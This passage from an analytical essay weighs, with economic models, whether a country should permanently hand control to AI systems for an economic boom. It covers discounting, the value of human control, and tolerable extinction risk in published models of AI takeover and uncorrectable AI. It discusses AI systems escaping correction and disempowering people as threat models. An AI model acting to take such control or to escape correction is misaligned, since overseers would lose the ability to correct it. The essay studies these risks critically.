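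The error is far larger for the consortium's offer, which adds 5.4 to wellbeing in year 30 with the same η. An analyst who values the extra consumption at what one more unit is worth to people without the boom gets 220, about forty times the true gain. Using what one more unit is worth to people who have had the boom gives 1.0, less than a fifth of the true gain.

Dietz and Hepburn tested whether such errors matter in practice. They used DICE, Nordhaus's climate model, to value a plan to hold carbon dioxide at 420 parts per million. With ρ at 1% and η at 0.5, the shortcut undervalued the plan by $25 trillion, about 30% of its true value. With η at 1, the plan was slightly beneficial, but the shortcut made it look harmful if the growth rate came from the path with the plan or from an imaginary path without climate damage. They also studied a hydroelectric dam in Laos that cost about a tenth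 of the country's yearly consumption to build. At some values of η between 3 and 3.75, the shortcut made the dam look beneficial when it reduced wellbeing or harmful when it raised wellbeing, depending on which growth path supplied the discount rate.

Dietz and Hepburn count 62 out of 103 published estimates of the benefit of cutting emissions that use a discount rate chosen without considering how the cuts would affect growth. If a dam in Laos is large enough to make this method inaccurate, nobody should use it for a choice that multiplies consumption by hundreds.

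### If people end up poorer

If η is 1.5 and consumption shrinks by 2% a year, ηg is −3%, and a unit of goods in year 30 is worth 2.5 times as much as a unit today.

This could happen even during a boom, because g in the Ramsey rule is the growth of people's consumption, not of economic output. If output grows at a continuously compounded rate of 20% a year but people's share of it shrinks at 22%, their consumption falls at 2%. People could vote for a larger share before a handover, but afterwards they would depend on the AI systems to give them one.

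Suppose a handover has a 90% chance of raising people's consumption by 10% a year and a 10% chance of lowering it by 2% a year. Relative to a unit of goods today, a unit in year 30 is worth 0.011 in the first case and 2.46 in the second, so its expected worth is 0.9 × 0.011 + 0.1 × 2.46, or 0.26. An analyst who put the average growth rate of 8.8% into the Ramsey rule would get 0.019, less than a tenth as much. Almost all the expected worth comes from the unlikely case in which people become poorer, which is also when they would most want to be able to change course.

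### The rising price of what does not grow

If the boom does make everybody rich, they will have more of whatever the economy can produce, but not of everything they want. Sterner and Persson (2008), in *An Even Sterner Review*, give the example of domestic servants. A century or two ago, perhaps 5% of people employed them. Incomes have risen enormously since then, but the share has not, because servants' wages rose at least as fast as everyone else's.

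Climate economists have worked out how quickly such prices rise. They measure how easily one good can replace another by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ. If the price of clean water rises by 1% relative to other goods, people buy σ% less of it relative to those goods. A low σ means that people find it hard to do without. Hoel and Sterner (2006), in *Discounting and Relative Prices*, show that if consumption grows at the rate g and the supply of the scarce good stays constant, its relative price rises each year by

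p = g / σ.

With 2% growth and σ at 0.5, the price rises by 4% a year and is about seven times as high after fifty years. If the amount of the scarce good is also growing or shrinking, its growth rate has to be subtracted from g first.

The rising price works against the growth term. To value the loss of a unit of the scarce good in the future, an analyst discounts at r but also allows for the higher price, so the net rate is r − p. As long as the good is a small part of what people value, this is approximately

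ρ + (η − 1/σ)g.

If η equals 1/σ, growth cancels out and the net discount rate is ρ, the rate the British government already uses for health. If η is below 1/σ, growth makes the loss matter more. For example, with η at 1, σ at 0.5 and 2% growth, the net rate is two percentage points below ρ. But with η at 2 and σ at 1, the net rate is ρ plus the growth rate, so 20% growth would make the later loss look trivial.

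Sterner and Persson tested how much this matters for climate policy. They changed DICE so that people got a tenth of their wellbeing from environmental goods that no market sells, set σ to 0.5, and kept Nordhaus's earlier δ of 3%. The best policy then held carbon dioxide to about 450 parts per million in 2100, roughly the same as with Stern's much lower δ. Without the change, the best policy let concentrations rise above 600. With σ at 1, the effect almost disappeared, so the result depends on an elasticity that they admit is hard to estimate.

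The British government accepts the argument but does not adjust its discount rate to reflect it. HM Treasury's *Environmental Discount Rate Review* (2021) recommended raising the values of environmental effects over time to allow for scarcity, and rejected a lower discount rate for them as an imprecise way to do so. Freeman and Groom take the same view. For a handover, too, it seems better to value control separately than to look for a single discount rate for both control and money.

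### Is control such a good?

Wealth gives people more control over their private lives, since rich people can choose where to live and whether to work. But economic growth does not seem to give citizens as a whole more say over how their country is run, because an economy cannot produce more final decisions for everyone the way it can produce more telephones.

To see what this could mean for the consortium's offer, suppose control, private and collective together, makes up a tenth of what people value today. If the country refuses, control stays as it is. If it accepts, people keep some private choices but lose human steering, and their total control falls to a tenth of its present level. Hoel and Sterner's model combines consumption C and the scarce good E, each set at 1 today, into an overall living standard:

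[0.9 · C^(1−1/σ) + 0.1 · E^(1−1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

| Elasticity of substitution σ | Relative price of control after 50 years of 2% growth | Living standard in year 30 if the country refuses | Living standard in year 30 if it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 times today's | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.5 times | 1.7 | 49 |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 1.7 | 176 |
| 2 | 1.6 times | 1.7 | 328 |

With σ at 0.5, people with 400 times today's consumption are no better off than people today, and even infinite wealth would not raise their living standard above 1.0. With σ at 0.8, the boom makes them far better off than refusing would. Refusing leaves the country better off in year 30 only if σ is below about 0.55. This threshold rises to about 0.7 if the handover leaves people with just a hundredth of their control. Neither δ nor η affects these thresholds, because the comparison is between living standards in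 the same year.

Hoel and Sterner think a σ between 0.5 and 1 is reasonable for the environment. Nobody has measured σ for control, and the answer changes within that range. The model also implies that, with σ at 1 or less, people with no control have a living standard of zero, however rich they are. This seems wrong, since most people in history had no say in how they were governed, and many had lives worth living. Control has no natural unit, so "a tenth" is only an illustration.

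Sterner and Persson also point out that when a good has many parts, the parts that are hardest to replace become an ever larger share of what people value, so the average elasticity across the parts is the wrong one to use. Few people would miss having a say in the timing of traffic lights, but it is hard to think of a substitute for being able to remove a government that mistreats them. If so, a country could delegate a great deal and lose little, provided it kept the few powers that nothing else can replace. Most of the loss in the table would come from giving up those powers.

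### Control as protection

People may want control because it protects them, because they value it for its own sake, or both. AI systems that govern well could replace control as a form of protection. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) describes a delegate's failings by the gap between what the delegate pursues and what is good for the person it acts for. If that gap is zero and stays zero, people who lose control are no less protected. Losing it could even help, since people with control have started wars and ruined economies.

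Even small mistakes can matter if nobody can undo them. After the boom, people would have about 220 times the consumption they would have had without it. If the AI systems made one lasting mistake a year, each reducing consumption by 1%, that advantage would be gone after about 540 years. If people could undo every mistake within ten years, consumption would never be more than about 10% below what it would have been without the mistakes.

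AI systems might correct most of their own mistakes, and faster than any parliament could. But a system corrects only what it recognises as a mistake. If its goal is slightly wrong, it will treat the results as successes, and someone else must notice the problem and have the power to fix it. The value of this outside check depends on how likely such errors are. An analyst who has listed the ways a handover could go wrong, with a probability and a loss for each, has already included that value. Adding it again as part of the value of a scarce good would count it twice.

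According to Perrier, people value autonomy in itself, but they also need it for their preferences to count as their own. Satisfying a wish that someone else planted in a person is not as good as satisfying one the person formed freely. If AI systems shaped what people wanted, widespread contentment after a handover would therefore be weak evidence that it had gone well.

### What people pay to keep a decision

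Most people say they value having a say, but that could be because they expect to make better decisions for themselves than others would. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013) designed an experiment to separate this motive from valuing control for its own sake. A "principal" and an "agent" faced a project that could be carried out in two ways, and they might prefer different ones. Whoever held the decision right chose the way and how much effort to put in. More effort cost more money but made success more likely.

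The principal started with the right to decide and had to name the least effort she would accept from the agent. If the agent had chosen at least that much effort, he made the decision, and otherwise she did. Her best strategy was to name the level at which she was equally happy to keep the decision or give it up. At that level, each option amounted to a lottery with known prizes and chances. Later, the experimenters showed her the same two lotteries without mentioning the game and asked how much each was worth to her.

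A principal who cared only about money would have valued the two lotteries equally, because she had been indifferent between the choices that led to them. On average, principals valued the lottery from delegating 16.7% more than the one from keeping control, so in the game they had been giving up money to stay in control. Neither differences in people's attitudes to risk nor their guesses about what the agent would do can explain the gap, because the same person valued both lotteries.

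Most subjects put a positive value on control in all ten versions of the game. The amount they gave up to keep it rose with the stakes, which Bartling and colleagues take as a sign that the result matters outside the laboratory. The amount was also larger when the two players' interests were more closely aligned, which suggests that people would still care about control even if an AI system shared their aims. Bartling and colleagues also cite research showing that entrepreneurs and scientists accept lower earnings for work that gives them more autonomy.

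Taken literally, though, a figure of 16.7% supports the consortium. A country that would give up a seventh of its income to stay in control should gladly exchange control for 220 times as much consumption. But the subjects gave up one decision in a game and kept control of everything else in their lives, so applying the figure to a handover repeats the mistake of using marginal values for a non-marginal change. In the model above, with σ at 0.5, people today would give up a tenth of their control for 1.25% more consumption. They would want 12.5% more for half of it and 80% more for four-fifths, and no amount would be enough for nine-tenths. People may therefore accept little compensation for losing some control and still require a great deal for losing most of it, although the experiment gives no evidence that the compensation they require rises this way.

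A later experiment, *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020), makes it less clear that the subjects were paying for anything like steering. People in both France and Japan valued control for its own sake, but of the three motives tested, only self-reliance was significant, not power over others or independence from them. A single vote among millions gives a person very little self-reliance. If that is what people want, they might lose less from a handover that left them with projects of their own than the first experiment suggests. An economy in which machines do all the useful work might take away self-reliance even if people kept full political control.

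### People who are glad to delegate

The strongest evidence against valuing control highly is that people readily give it up. Passengers let pilots fly the plane, and patients choose a surgeon for her results, not for how many decisions she leaves to them. Voters in many democracies accept that an independent central bank sets interest rates. Millions of people have moved to Gulf monarchies for higher wages, though they cannot vote there. Even the principals in Zurich were willing to hand over the decision if the agent put in enough effort. On this view, people mainly want good outcomes, and they will stop worrying about control once AI systems have governed well for a few years.

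This is probably right about most decisions, and is a good reason to doubt very low values of σ for control as a whole. But in nearly all these cases people can still change their minds. A patient can find another surgeon, a parliament can change the central bank's mandate, and most migrants can go home. Their willingness to delegate is evidence about how people view reversible delegation, and it is hard to know how many would have agreed if they could never withdraw.

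Few countries have permanently given up their say in how they are governed in return for wealth. Scotland came close in 1707, when its parliament agreed to a perpetual union with England, partly to gain access to English trade. But Scotland kept seats in the new parliament, and in 2014 its people voted on whether to leave.

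## How much risk growth models accept from AI

So far the consortium's offer has come with a promise that nobody would die because of it, which no developer could honestly make. Several economists and philosophers have asked how large a chance of extinction would be worth accepting for AI's potential benefits, and their answers range from about one in a million to 97%. Most of the disagreement comes from their assumptions about the value of extra wealth and about whose lives count. The discount rate matters too, but a lower rate reduces the acceptable risk in some models and raises it in others.

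### Wealth against a chance of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone in any year that people use it. People have to decide when to stop. Using it for a little longer is worthwhile as long as

a · L ≤ g,

where a is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth that AI brings, and L is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans' consumption is about $40,000 each, and economists typically value a year of life there at about $250,000, so L is about 6. An AI that brings 10% growth is then worth starting only if its yearly chance of killing everyone is below 1.7%.

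As in Aschenbrenner's model, people should become more cautious as they get richer. How quickly this happens depends on η. If the risk is 1% a year and η is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times as rich but expose them to a 33% chance of extinction. If η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have run a 4% chance of extinction. At a risk of 2% a year, they should never start. Jones says he made up both risks. The model also implies that poorer people today would accept more risk than richer people. If η is 2, someone with half the average consumption would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% to start using the AI, while someone with twice the average would accept only 0.8%.

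His second model is closer to the consortium's offer, because people decide only once. With probability x the AI kills everybody immediately, and otherwise consumption grows at 10% for ever. Call the value of the future V₀ if people refuse and V₁ if they accept and the AI works. Extinction counts as zero. Accepting is better if (1 − x) · V₁ is greater than V₀, so the largest acceptable risk is

x* = 1 − V₀/V₁.

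The acceptable risk is 35% if η is close to 1, 4.9% if it is 2 and 1.9% if it is 3. Growiec and Prettner report that forecasters on Metaculus put the risk of extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, while several heads of leading AI companies have mentioned a chance of disaster of about 10–25%. With η at 2, only the forecasters' figure would be acceptable.

Faster growth barely changes this once η is above 1, because utility is then bounded. Even a singularity, which in this model means infinite consumption straight away, has a cutoff of

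x* = 1/(1 + (η − 1)L) × 1/(1 + (η − 1)g/d).

Here g is ordinary growth without AI, and d is the rate at which the model discounts total wellbeing, equal to ρ plus the death rate minus the birth rate. Jones sets both at 2%. With η at 2 and L at 6, the formula gives 1/7 × 1/2, or about 7%. If people today have 6 units of wellbeing a year, the most anyone could ever have is 7, so people today are 1/7 below the maximum. The 1/2 accounts for ordinary growth, which would gradually close the same gap without any risk.

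On these assumptions, the consortium's thirty-year boom would justify a 5.9% chance of extinction, if losing control did not itself make people worse off. But this assumes the only alternative is 2% growth. If reversible delegation could deliver 5% growth, moving from 5% to 10% would justify a risk of 1.7%, compared with 4.9% for moving from 2% to 10%, so a country that compares a handover only with continued 2% growth will accept too much risk.

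### The same gamble after an AI takeover

In Growiec and Prettner's model, an AI takeover, which amounts to a handover of control, raises consumption growth from 1.75% a year to 5–40%. If the AI systems' goals conflict with human survival, everyone dies, either immediately or later. The table shows what a planner trying to maximise wellbeing would accept in return for 30% growth. The "chance" rows give the highest probability of immediate extinction the planner would accept. In the "date" rows, extinction is certain, and the figure is the earliest year the planner would accept, counted from the takeover.

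| | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1, chance | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| η = 1, date | 267 | 85 | 42 | 30 |
| η = 1.5, chance | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| η = 1.5, date | 3,567 | 613 | 196 | 118 |
| η = 2, chance | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |
| η = 2, date | 6,551 | 1,186 | 379 | 225 |

They regard η = 1.5 and ρ = 3% as realistic, which makes the highest tolerable chance of extinction 0.28%. One sentence in their paper gives 0.0028%, but their table and later discussion both support 0.28%. The same planner would accept certain extinction in 196 years. The two answers are consistent because, at 3% a year, everything after year 196 carries 0.28% of the weight. Few people would refuse a one-in-300 chance of extinction today but accept certain extinction in two centuries, which is a good reason to doubt that 3% is the right rate for wellbeing.

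The 0.28% is far below the percentages in the other model mainly because Growiec and Prettner use a much higher value of life. They measure consumption as a multiple of what people need to survive, and their results imply that people today have about 47,000 times that minimum. With η at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for an average American, compared with the $250,000 that Jones uses. With η at 2, it is worth nearly $1.9 billion. If a year of life is instead worth 6 years of consumption (L = 6), with all else equal, the tolerable chance rises from 0.28% to about 16%. Their conclusion that a planner would refuse almost any risk therefore depends on a value of life far above the one implied by what people pay for their own safety.

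But such payments may understate the value of avoiding extinction. In both models, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people see a difference and would want stricter limits. In both models, η also determines both how quickly extra consumption loses value and how much risk to its survival humanity should accept. Growiec and Prettner warn that the two may not be closely related. Someone could think a second car adds little to life and still be willing to take large risks, or the reverse.

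Their model also covers AI systems that start with the right goals but that nobody can correct when circumstances change. They assume that this leads to extinction after fifty years. In the baseline case, with an added 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, the planner would tolerate a 1.2% chance of this delayed extinction. If the yearly risk instead keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should never accept the risk. This part of the model is especially relevant here because being unable to correct AI systems is a central feature of a handover. But the model counts that inability as a loss only if it eventually kills people.

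### Longer lives

The value of extra years of life is not capped in the way the value of extra consumption is. Jones therefore considers an AI that also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With 10% growth, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% if η is 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% if η is 3. He reasons that dying because of AI is no worse for a person than dying of cancer, so a large reduction in ordinary deaths can make up for a large risk of extinction.

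In his model, though, longer lives matter only because they mean more people. He keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. He also shows that permanent growth is not essential. If the same number of people are born each year and each lives twice as long, the population doubles, and with no discounting that justifies a risk of up to 50%. But if people who lived longer also had fewer children, so that the population followed the same path as before, longer lives would not raise total wellbeing, and the cutoff with η at 2 would fall back to 4.9%.

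Most people who hope that AI will cure ageing are thinking of themselves and the people they love, not of a larger population. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people already alive. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it increases their life expectancy if

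(1 − x) · 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 33%.

The 97% cutoff assumes that a year of life in the distant future counts as much as next year. With pure time preference δ at 3%, the 40 years are worth about 18 years now and the 1,400 are worth about 33, so the cutoff falls to 44%. Bostrom also allows for people valuing each additional year less as their lives get longer. Adding his middle estimate of that effect lowers the cutoff to 35%. The cutoff also assumes that only AI can extend life so far. If ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy to 200 years, the cutoff at 3% would be 12% instead of 44%, before allowing for the declining value of extra years.

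The acceptable risk also depends on age. At a 3% discount rate, someone with ten years left to live should accept a risk of up to 76%, while someone with sixty years left should accept only up to 34%. Bostrom adds that poor or ill people have less to lose and more to gain, so a policy of giving them priority would favour an earlier launch.

### How long the living should wait

Most of Bostrom's paper is about when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the systems safer, but people keep dying in the meantime. Let the risk fall at a rate s each year, and let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 2.5% and about 0.07%. If life is equally good before and after, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

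x = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + δ + s).

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year. Without discounting, people should wait about nine years, until the risk is 32%. With a discount rate δ of 3%, they should wait about fifteen years, until it is 23%. Discounting makes people care less about the centuries that superintelligence might add, but they still care almost as much about surviving the next few decades, so they want a safer launch.

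Discounting can instead shorten the best delay if superintelligence also makes each year better, because impatient people do not want to wait for better years. If life after the launch is twice as good, discounting at 3% shortens the best delay in this example from 8.5 years to 5.7. Bostrom's formulas imply that discounting shortens the delay when life becomes more than 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/s times as good. At this rate of safety progress, the threshold is about 1.5 times. If the risk fell by only 1% a year, it would be about 3.4 times.

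Bostrom concludes that developers should often move quickly towards the capability, then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. He summarises this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

### Objections to counting only the living

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this approach reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it leaves out future generations and counts only how long and how well people live, not what else they want. Many people want humanity to continue after they die. Most would probably not accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of being killed by AI for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, a requirement Bostrom does not discuss.

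Bostrom does consider people's concern for one another, but only for people who are already alive. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchild's sake, while the grandchild may want an earlier one for the grandmother's sake, and he thinks these wishes roughly cancel out.

Including later people greatly lowers the acceptable risk. Suppose that, if humanity survives the decision, later generations will enjoy 10,000 years of life for every person now alive, whether or not people launch superintelligence. Counting those years fully lowers the 97% cutoff to 12%, and giving them a tenth of full weight lowers it to 57%. With 100,000 years for every person now alive, counted fully, the cutoff is 1.3%. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions about medicine can therefore still reject a risk of a few per cent.

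He replies that he chose this perspective to find out what it implies. He leaves future generations for later work and states in the paper that its models do not by themselves support any policy. He has since told critics that he would not endorse the perspective all things considered, though it could form part of a more complicated view, and that governments mostly look after people who are already alive. This is a reasonable defence of the exercise, but Haggstrom anticipated it, arguing that a philosopher is still responsible for which questions he chooses to publish on first. The comparison with surgery also seems misleading, because a patient who agrees to an operation risks only their own life, while the people launching superintelligence would also risk everyone else's and the existence of all later generations.

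Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says x can also stand for the share of people who die. Under his simplest model, it would then be worth killing 97% of humanity for certain if the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which almost everyone would find monstrous. Bostrom answered that the model shows only what would raise life expectancy, not what is acceptable. He added that deliberately killing people may be worse than allowing a risky technology to go ahead, and that the scheme would leave survivors and victims with very unequal lives. These are good reasons to reject the scheme. But if there is a limit on what people may do to others to lengthen average lives, it would also count against the original gamble, at least for those who did not agree to it.

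### Why patience has opposite effects

In all these models, the acceptable risk is the share of a successful future's value that comes from the AI. That share depends on how much better off people are each year with the AI than without it. Discounting less gives later years more weight, so it lowers the acceptable risk if the AI's advantage fades over time and raises it if the advantage grows. If the AI multiplies wellbeing by the same factor at every date, as in Ord's example, the discount rate makes no difference.

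Jones found both effects when he cut ρ minus the birth rate from 1% to −0.45%. With η at 2, the risk cutoff for a singularity that leaves the death rate unchanged fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, while the cutoff for one that also halves the death rate rose from 30% to 91%.

The cutoff for wealth alone falls because ordinary growth also brings people close to the ceiling, so after a few centuries they are barely better off with the singularity than without it. This assumes growth continues without AI. If it stopped today, the singularity's advantage would last forever and the cutoff would be 14% at any discount rate.

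The advantage from longer lives keeps growing, because each year's lower death rate adds to an ever larger population. But this assumes ordinary medicine would never catch up. If it halved the death rate after a hundred years, the 91% would fall to 39%.

Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher chance of immediate extinction. Their table supports this when η is 1, because wellbeing then has no ceiling and the benefit of faster growth keeps increasing. But when η is 1.5, reducing ρ from 3% to 0.2% lowers the tolerable chance from 0.28% to 0.08%, and the pattern is the same when η is 2. At these values of η, a little more patience raises the tolerable chance only when ρ is high, and then only slightly, because even a boom takes some years to make people rich.

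A country that cares about the far future should therefore be especially wary of handing control to AI at the risk of extinction for an economic boom alone. It has more reason to take a risk for longer lives, or for any other lasting benefit that it could not get more safely later.

Fear of extinction can make people less patient. In *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025), parents who care about their descendants can partly make up for their own mortality by having children, but nothing makes up for everyone's extinction. For a family line of constant size, the discount rate equals the yearly chance of extinction. People who come to believe this chance is high should therefore discount the future more and invest less in protecting it. An extra 1% annual risk of extinction from other causes would raise the cutoff for a singularity in Jones's model, with η at 2, from 7.1% to 8.6%.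 This reasoning is sound only for background dangers, not for a danger that the investment would remove.

### If people survive the failure

All three models treat failure mainly as death. Growiec and Prettner include permanent disempowerment in their definition of "AI doom", but in their calculations they assign everyone zero wellbeing after doom. Bostrom notes that superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave many people alive, and suggests that the tolerable chance of building such a system could therefore be as high as 100%, though this depends on what their lives would be like.

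A simple extension can allow for survivors. Suppose that after a failure people keep a share φ of the wellbeing they would have had if the country had refused. Accepting is then better if (1 − x) · V₁ + x · φ · V₀ is greater than V₀, which gives

x < (V₁ − V₀)/(V₁ − φV₀).

This reduces to the original condition when φ is zero. The table applies it to the cutoffs above, but only as an illustration, since nobody knows what φ would be. A negative φ means that survivors' lives would be worse than no life at all.

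| Original model | φ = −0.5 | φ = 0 | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, 10% growth, η near 1 | 26% | 35% | 52% | 84% |
| Jones, 10% growth, η = 2 | 3.3% | 4.9% | 9% | 34% |
| Jones, 10% growth, η = 3 | 1.3% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 16% |
| Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth, η = 1.5, ρ = 3% | 0.19% | 0.28% | 0.56% | 2.7% |
| Bostrom, δ = 3% | 35% | 44% | 61% | 89% |

A country could accept a much larger chance of disempowerment than of extinction if survivors would keep nine-tenths of their wellbeing (φ = 0.9). However, disempowerment may also be much more likely, and the country has to count both risks. With 10% growth and η at 2, a 2% chance of extinction and a 20% chance of such disempowerment would together cancel the expected gain. An analyst who considered only extinction would compare 2% with the 4.9% cutoff and wrongly recommend accepting the risk.

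φ also has to describe the whole future after a failure. AI systems that are mildly negligent might leave people almost as well off as before for a century and then gradually make their lives worse. Someone who discounts at 3% could still put φ near 0.9, because the bad centuries would hardly count. With a rate of 0.1%, φ would be much lower, and so would the acceptable chance of failure.

The extension still counts no loss from a successful handover, although people would lose control even if the AI systems governed well. With 10% growth and η at 2, a successful future is worth only about 5% more than refusing. If losing control made life in that future 4.9% worse, the country should refuse even with no risk of failure. With η near 1, success adds more than half to the value of the future, so losing control would have to reduce wellbeing by about 35% to have the same effect.

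### Spending to reduce the risk

A risk can be small enough to accept and still be worth reducing first. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. American policy typically values preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of dying is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual GDP per person, or about 5% of GDP a year if the danger is spread over two decades.

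Those figures measure what removing the risk would be worth, but not whether money can remove it. Jones therefore ran ten million simulations in which the chance of extinction ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of that risk that spending could ever eliminate ranged from none to all, and the period of danger ranged from five to twenty years. He also varied the value of life and the effectiveness of each dollar spent. In his central case, spending an entire year's GDP would reduce the risk only from 1% to 0.75%.

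The best level of spending during the dangerous period averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, because the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it. These results give no weight to later generations. Including one future population as large as today's raised the average to 18.4%. Allowing the risk to be as high as 10%, again without later generations, raised it to 20.7%. The input ranges are guesses, particularly for how much spending reduces the risk, so the averages are less informative than the finding that substantial spending is worthwhile under most combinations of inputs.

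Growiec and Prettner get a far larger figure. With η at 1, ρ at 3% and 30% growth, their planner would give up as much as 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At that growth rate, the sacrifice would set consumption back by only about seven years. The 87.5% is the most that complete safety could be worth, whereas the 8.1% is what people should spend when safety measures may not work.

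Jones thinks about $100 billion of safety spending in the United States, a third of one per cent of GDP, is easy to justify. People who disagree about δ can still agree on that spending, because the benefit to people already alive is enough to cover the cost.

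## Not knowing what descendants will value

All the calculations so far include a figure for how much worse life would be without steering. For people living in 2300, that figure is a guess about what they will care about. People today may fail to foresee what their descendants will want. They may also misjudge what is good for their descendants, which can differ from what those descendants want, as it does for a heavy smoker. A handover may itself change what people want.

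An advocate of the consortium's offer could argue that this ignorance makes the loss count for less, because descendants may not miss what they never had. An opponent could reply that the loss should count for more, because only the descendants will find out what they need. Environmental economists have studied both arguments, since people who cut down a forest cannot know how much their grandchildren would have valued it.

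### Leaving capacity instead of particular goods

The economist Robert Solow thought that not knowing what later generations will want should change what people try to leave them. In *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, he argues that sustainability must mean a duty "to preserve productive capacity for the indefinite future". A generation may burn its oil if it leaves something equally useful in its place. It doesn't need to guess whether people in 2150 will want more oil, music or farmland, because those people can put general productive capacity to whatever use they prefer.

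The consortium could claim to satisfy this duty 400 times over. But leaving descendants productive capacity makes up for not knowing their tastes only if they can decide what it produces. After a handover, AI systems would make every decision that a society has to make collectively.

How much should a generation hold back for successors whose tastes it cannot predict? Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, begin with a resource like oil, which people can use only once. At some later date, the wellbeing people get from any amount of it changes. With probability q it is multiplied by 1 + α, and otherwise by 1 − β, so the expected multiplier is

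Γ = q(1 + α) + (1 − q)(1 − β).

If Γ is 1, the best plan is the same as if tastes would never change. People should conserve more only if Γ is above 1. For example, suppose two generations share an oil field, with η at 1 and no discounting. If the second generation's enjoyment is equally likely to be 50% higher or 50% lower, the first should use half the oil. If the chance of higher enjoyment is 75%, Γ is 1.25 and the first generation should use 44%.

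The result changes for something people value while it is left alone, such as a forest. Beltratti and colleagues let only the value of the standing forest change. They find that people should always keep some of it, but uncertainty about its future value can make the best amount to keep larger or smaller than it would be with fixed tastes. The best amount is smaller if people are unlikely to come to value the forest more.

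A simple example shows why a forest differs from oil. Suppose an acre is worth 100 as timber whenever people fell it, and its value left standing will turn out to be either 150 or 50, with equal odds. Felling it now yields 100, which is also its average value standing. Leaving it for descendants to decide is worth 125 on average, because they can keep it if it turns out to be worth 150 and fell it for 100 otherwise. Steering is more like the forest, since descendants can give it up if they turn out not to care about it but can't get it back once it is lost. The extra 25 has to be weighed against the boom the country forgoes while it waits.

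Ayong Le Kama and Schubert (2004), in *Growth, Environment and Uncertain Future Preferences*, found that even an expected increase in concern for the environment may not justify conserving more. In their model, wellbeing depends on consumption C and environmental quality E, with a weight w that may rise or fall in future:

u = (C · E^w)^(1−η) / (1 − η).

If η is 1, this becomes ln C + w ln E, and people should conserve more if they expect w to rise on average. If η is above 1, the value of extra consumption also depends on the state of the environment. People with a poor environment and bad prospects should conserve more if their descendants will probably care more about nature. But in a country with a flourishing environment, descendants who care more about nature will already be doing well, so leaving them more adds less to their lives. If nobody knows when tastes will change, such a country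 may do best to consume heavily before they do. Ayong Le Kama and Schubert suggest that this could explain the attitude of many rich countries to global warming.

The finding helps the consortium less than it might seem to, because in the model the environment grows back at a constant rate, and steering would not. The result also depends on comparing the wellbeing of people with different values. The formula's comparison is rather arbitrary, since measuring environmental quality in different units would change which people count as well off.

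### Keeping the choice open

The forest example illustrates what economists call a preference for flexibility. Suppose someone has to book a restaurant for next month. One serves only fish, one only meat, and one both. If she knew what she would feel like eating, she would be just as happy with one of the first two. If she prefers the third to either of them, she seems to be unsure about her future tastes. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, David Kreps (1979) showed that, under certain conditions, people who choose between sets of options in this way behave as if they had listed their possible later tastes and valued each set by the best item it contains for each taste.

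Suppose the country believes that one permanent arrangement, A, has a 0.8 probability of suiting its descendants. Leaving the choice open gives them a good result with probability q, so it is better only if q is above 0.8. In Kreps's theory this always holds, because A stays on the menu and the people who choose later know what they want. Real descendants might fight over the choice, be tricked or choose badly, so q could be lower. If the boom also made a good result under A 20% better, and a bad result was worth nothing, q would have to be above 0.96.

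So being fairly sure that A would suit later people is not enough to justify making it permanent. The country must also think the arrangement is more reliable than its descendants' own judgement, after allowing for the boom.

If descendants keep control, later generations can correct a bad choice. Suppose each generation that inherits a bad arrangement has a 60% chance of fixing it, and each that inherits a good one has a 10% chance of spoiling it. In the long run, the arrangement will be good 86% of the time. If A, meanwhile, has a 5% chance in each generation of no longer suiting people, the probability that it suits them falls from 80% to 48% after ten generations.

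### If values will change anyway

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that people today would have liked the future they might lose to AI. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he argues that humans are culturally very pliable, that cultures have changed enormously over the last 100,000 years at a pace that roughly followed technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He concludes that descendants will soon have very different values from people today, with or without AI. If values change quickly enough, people now alive will have to live alongside these descendants and will have less power than they do.

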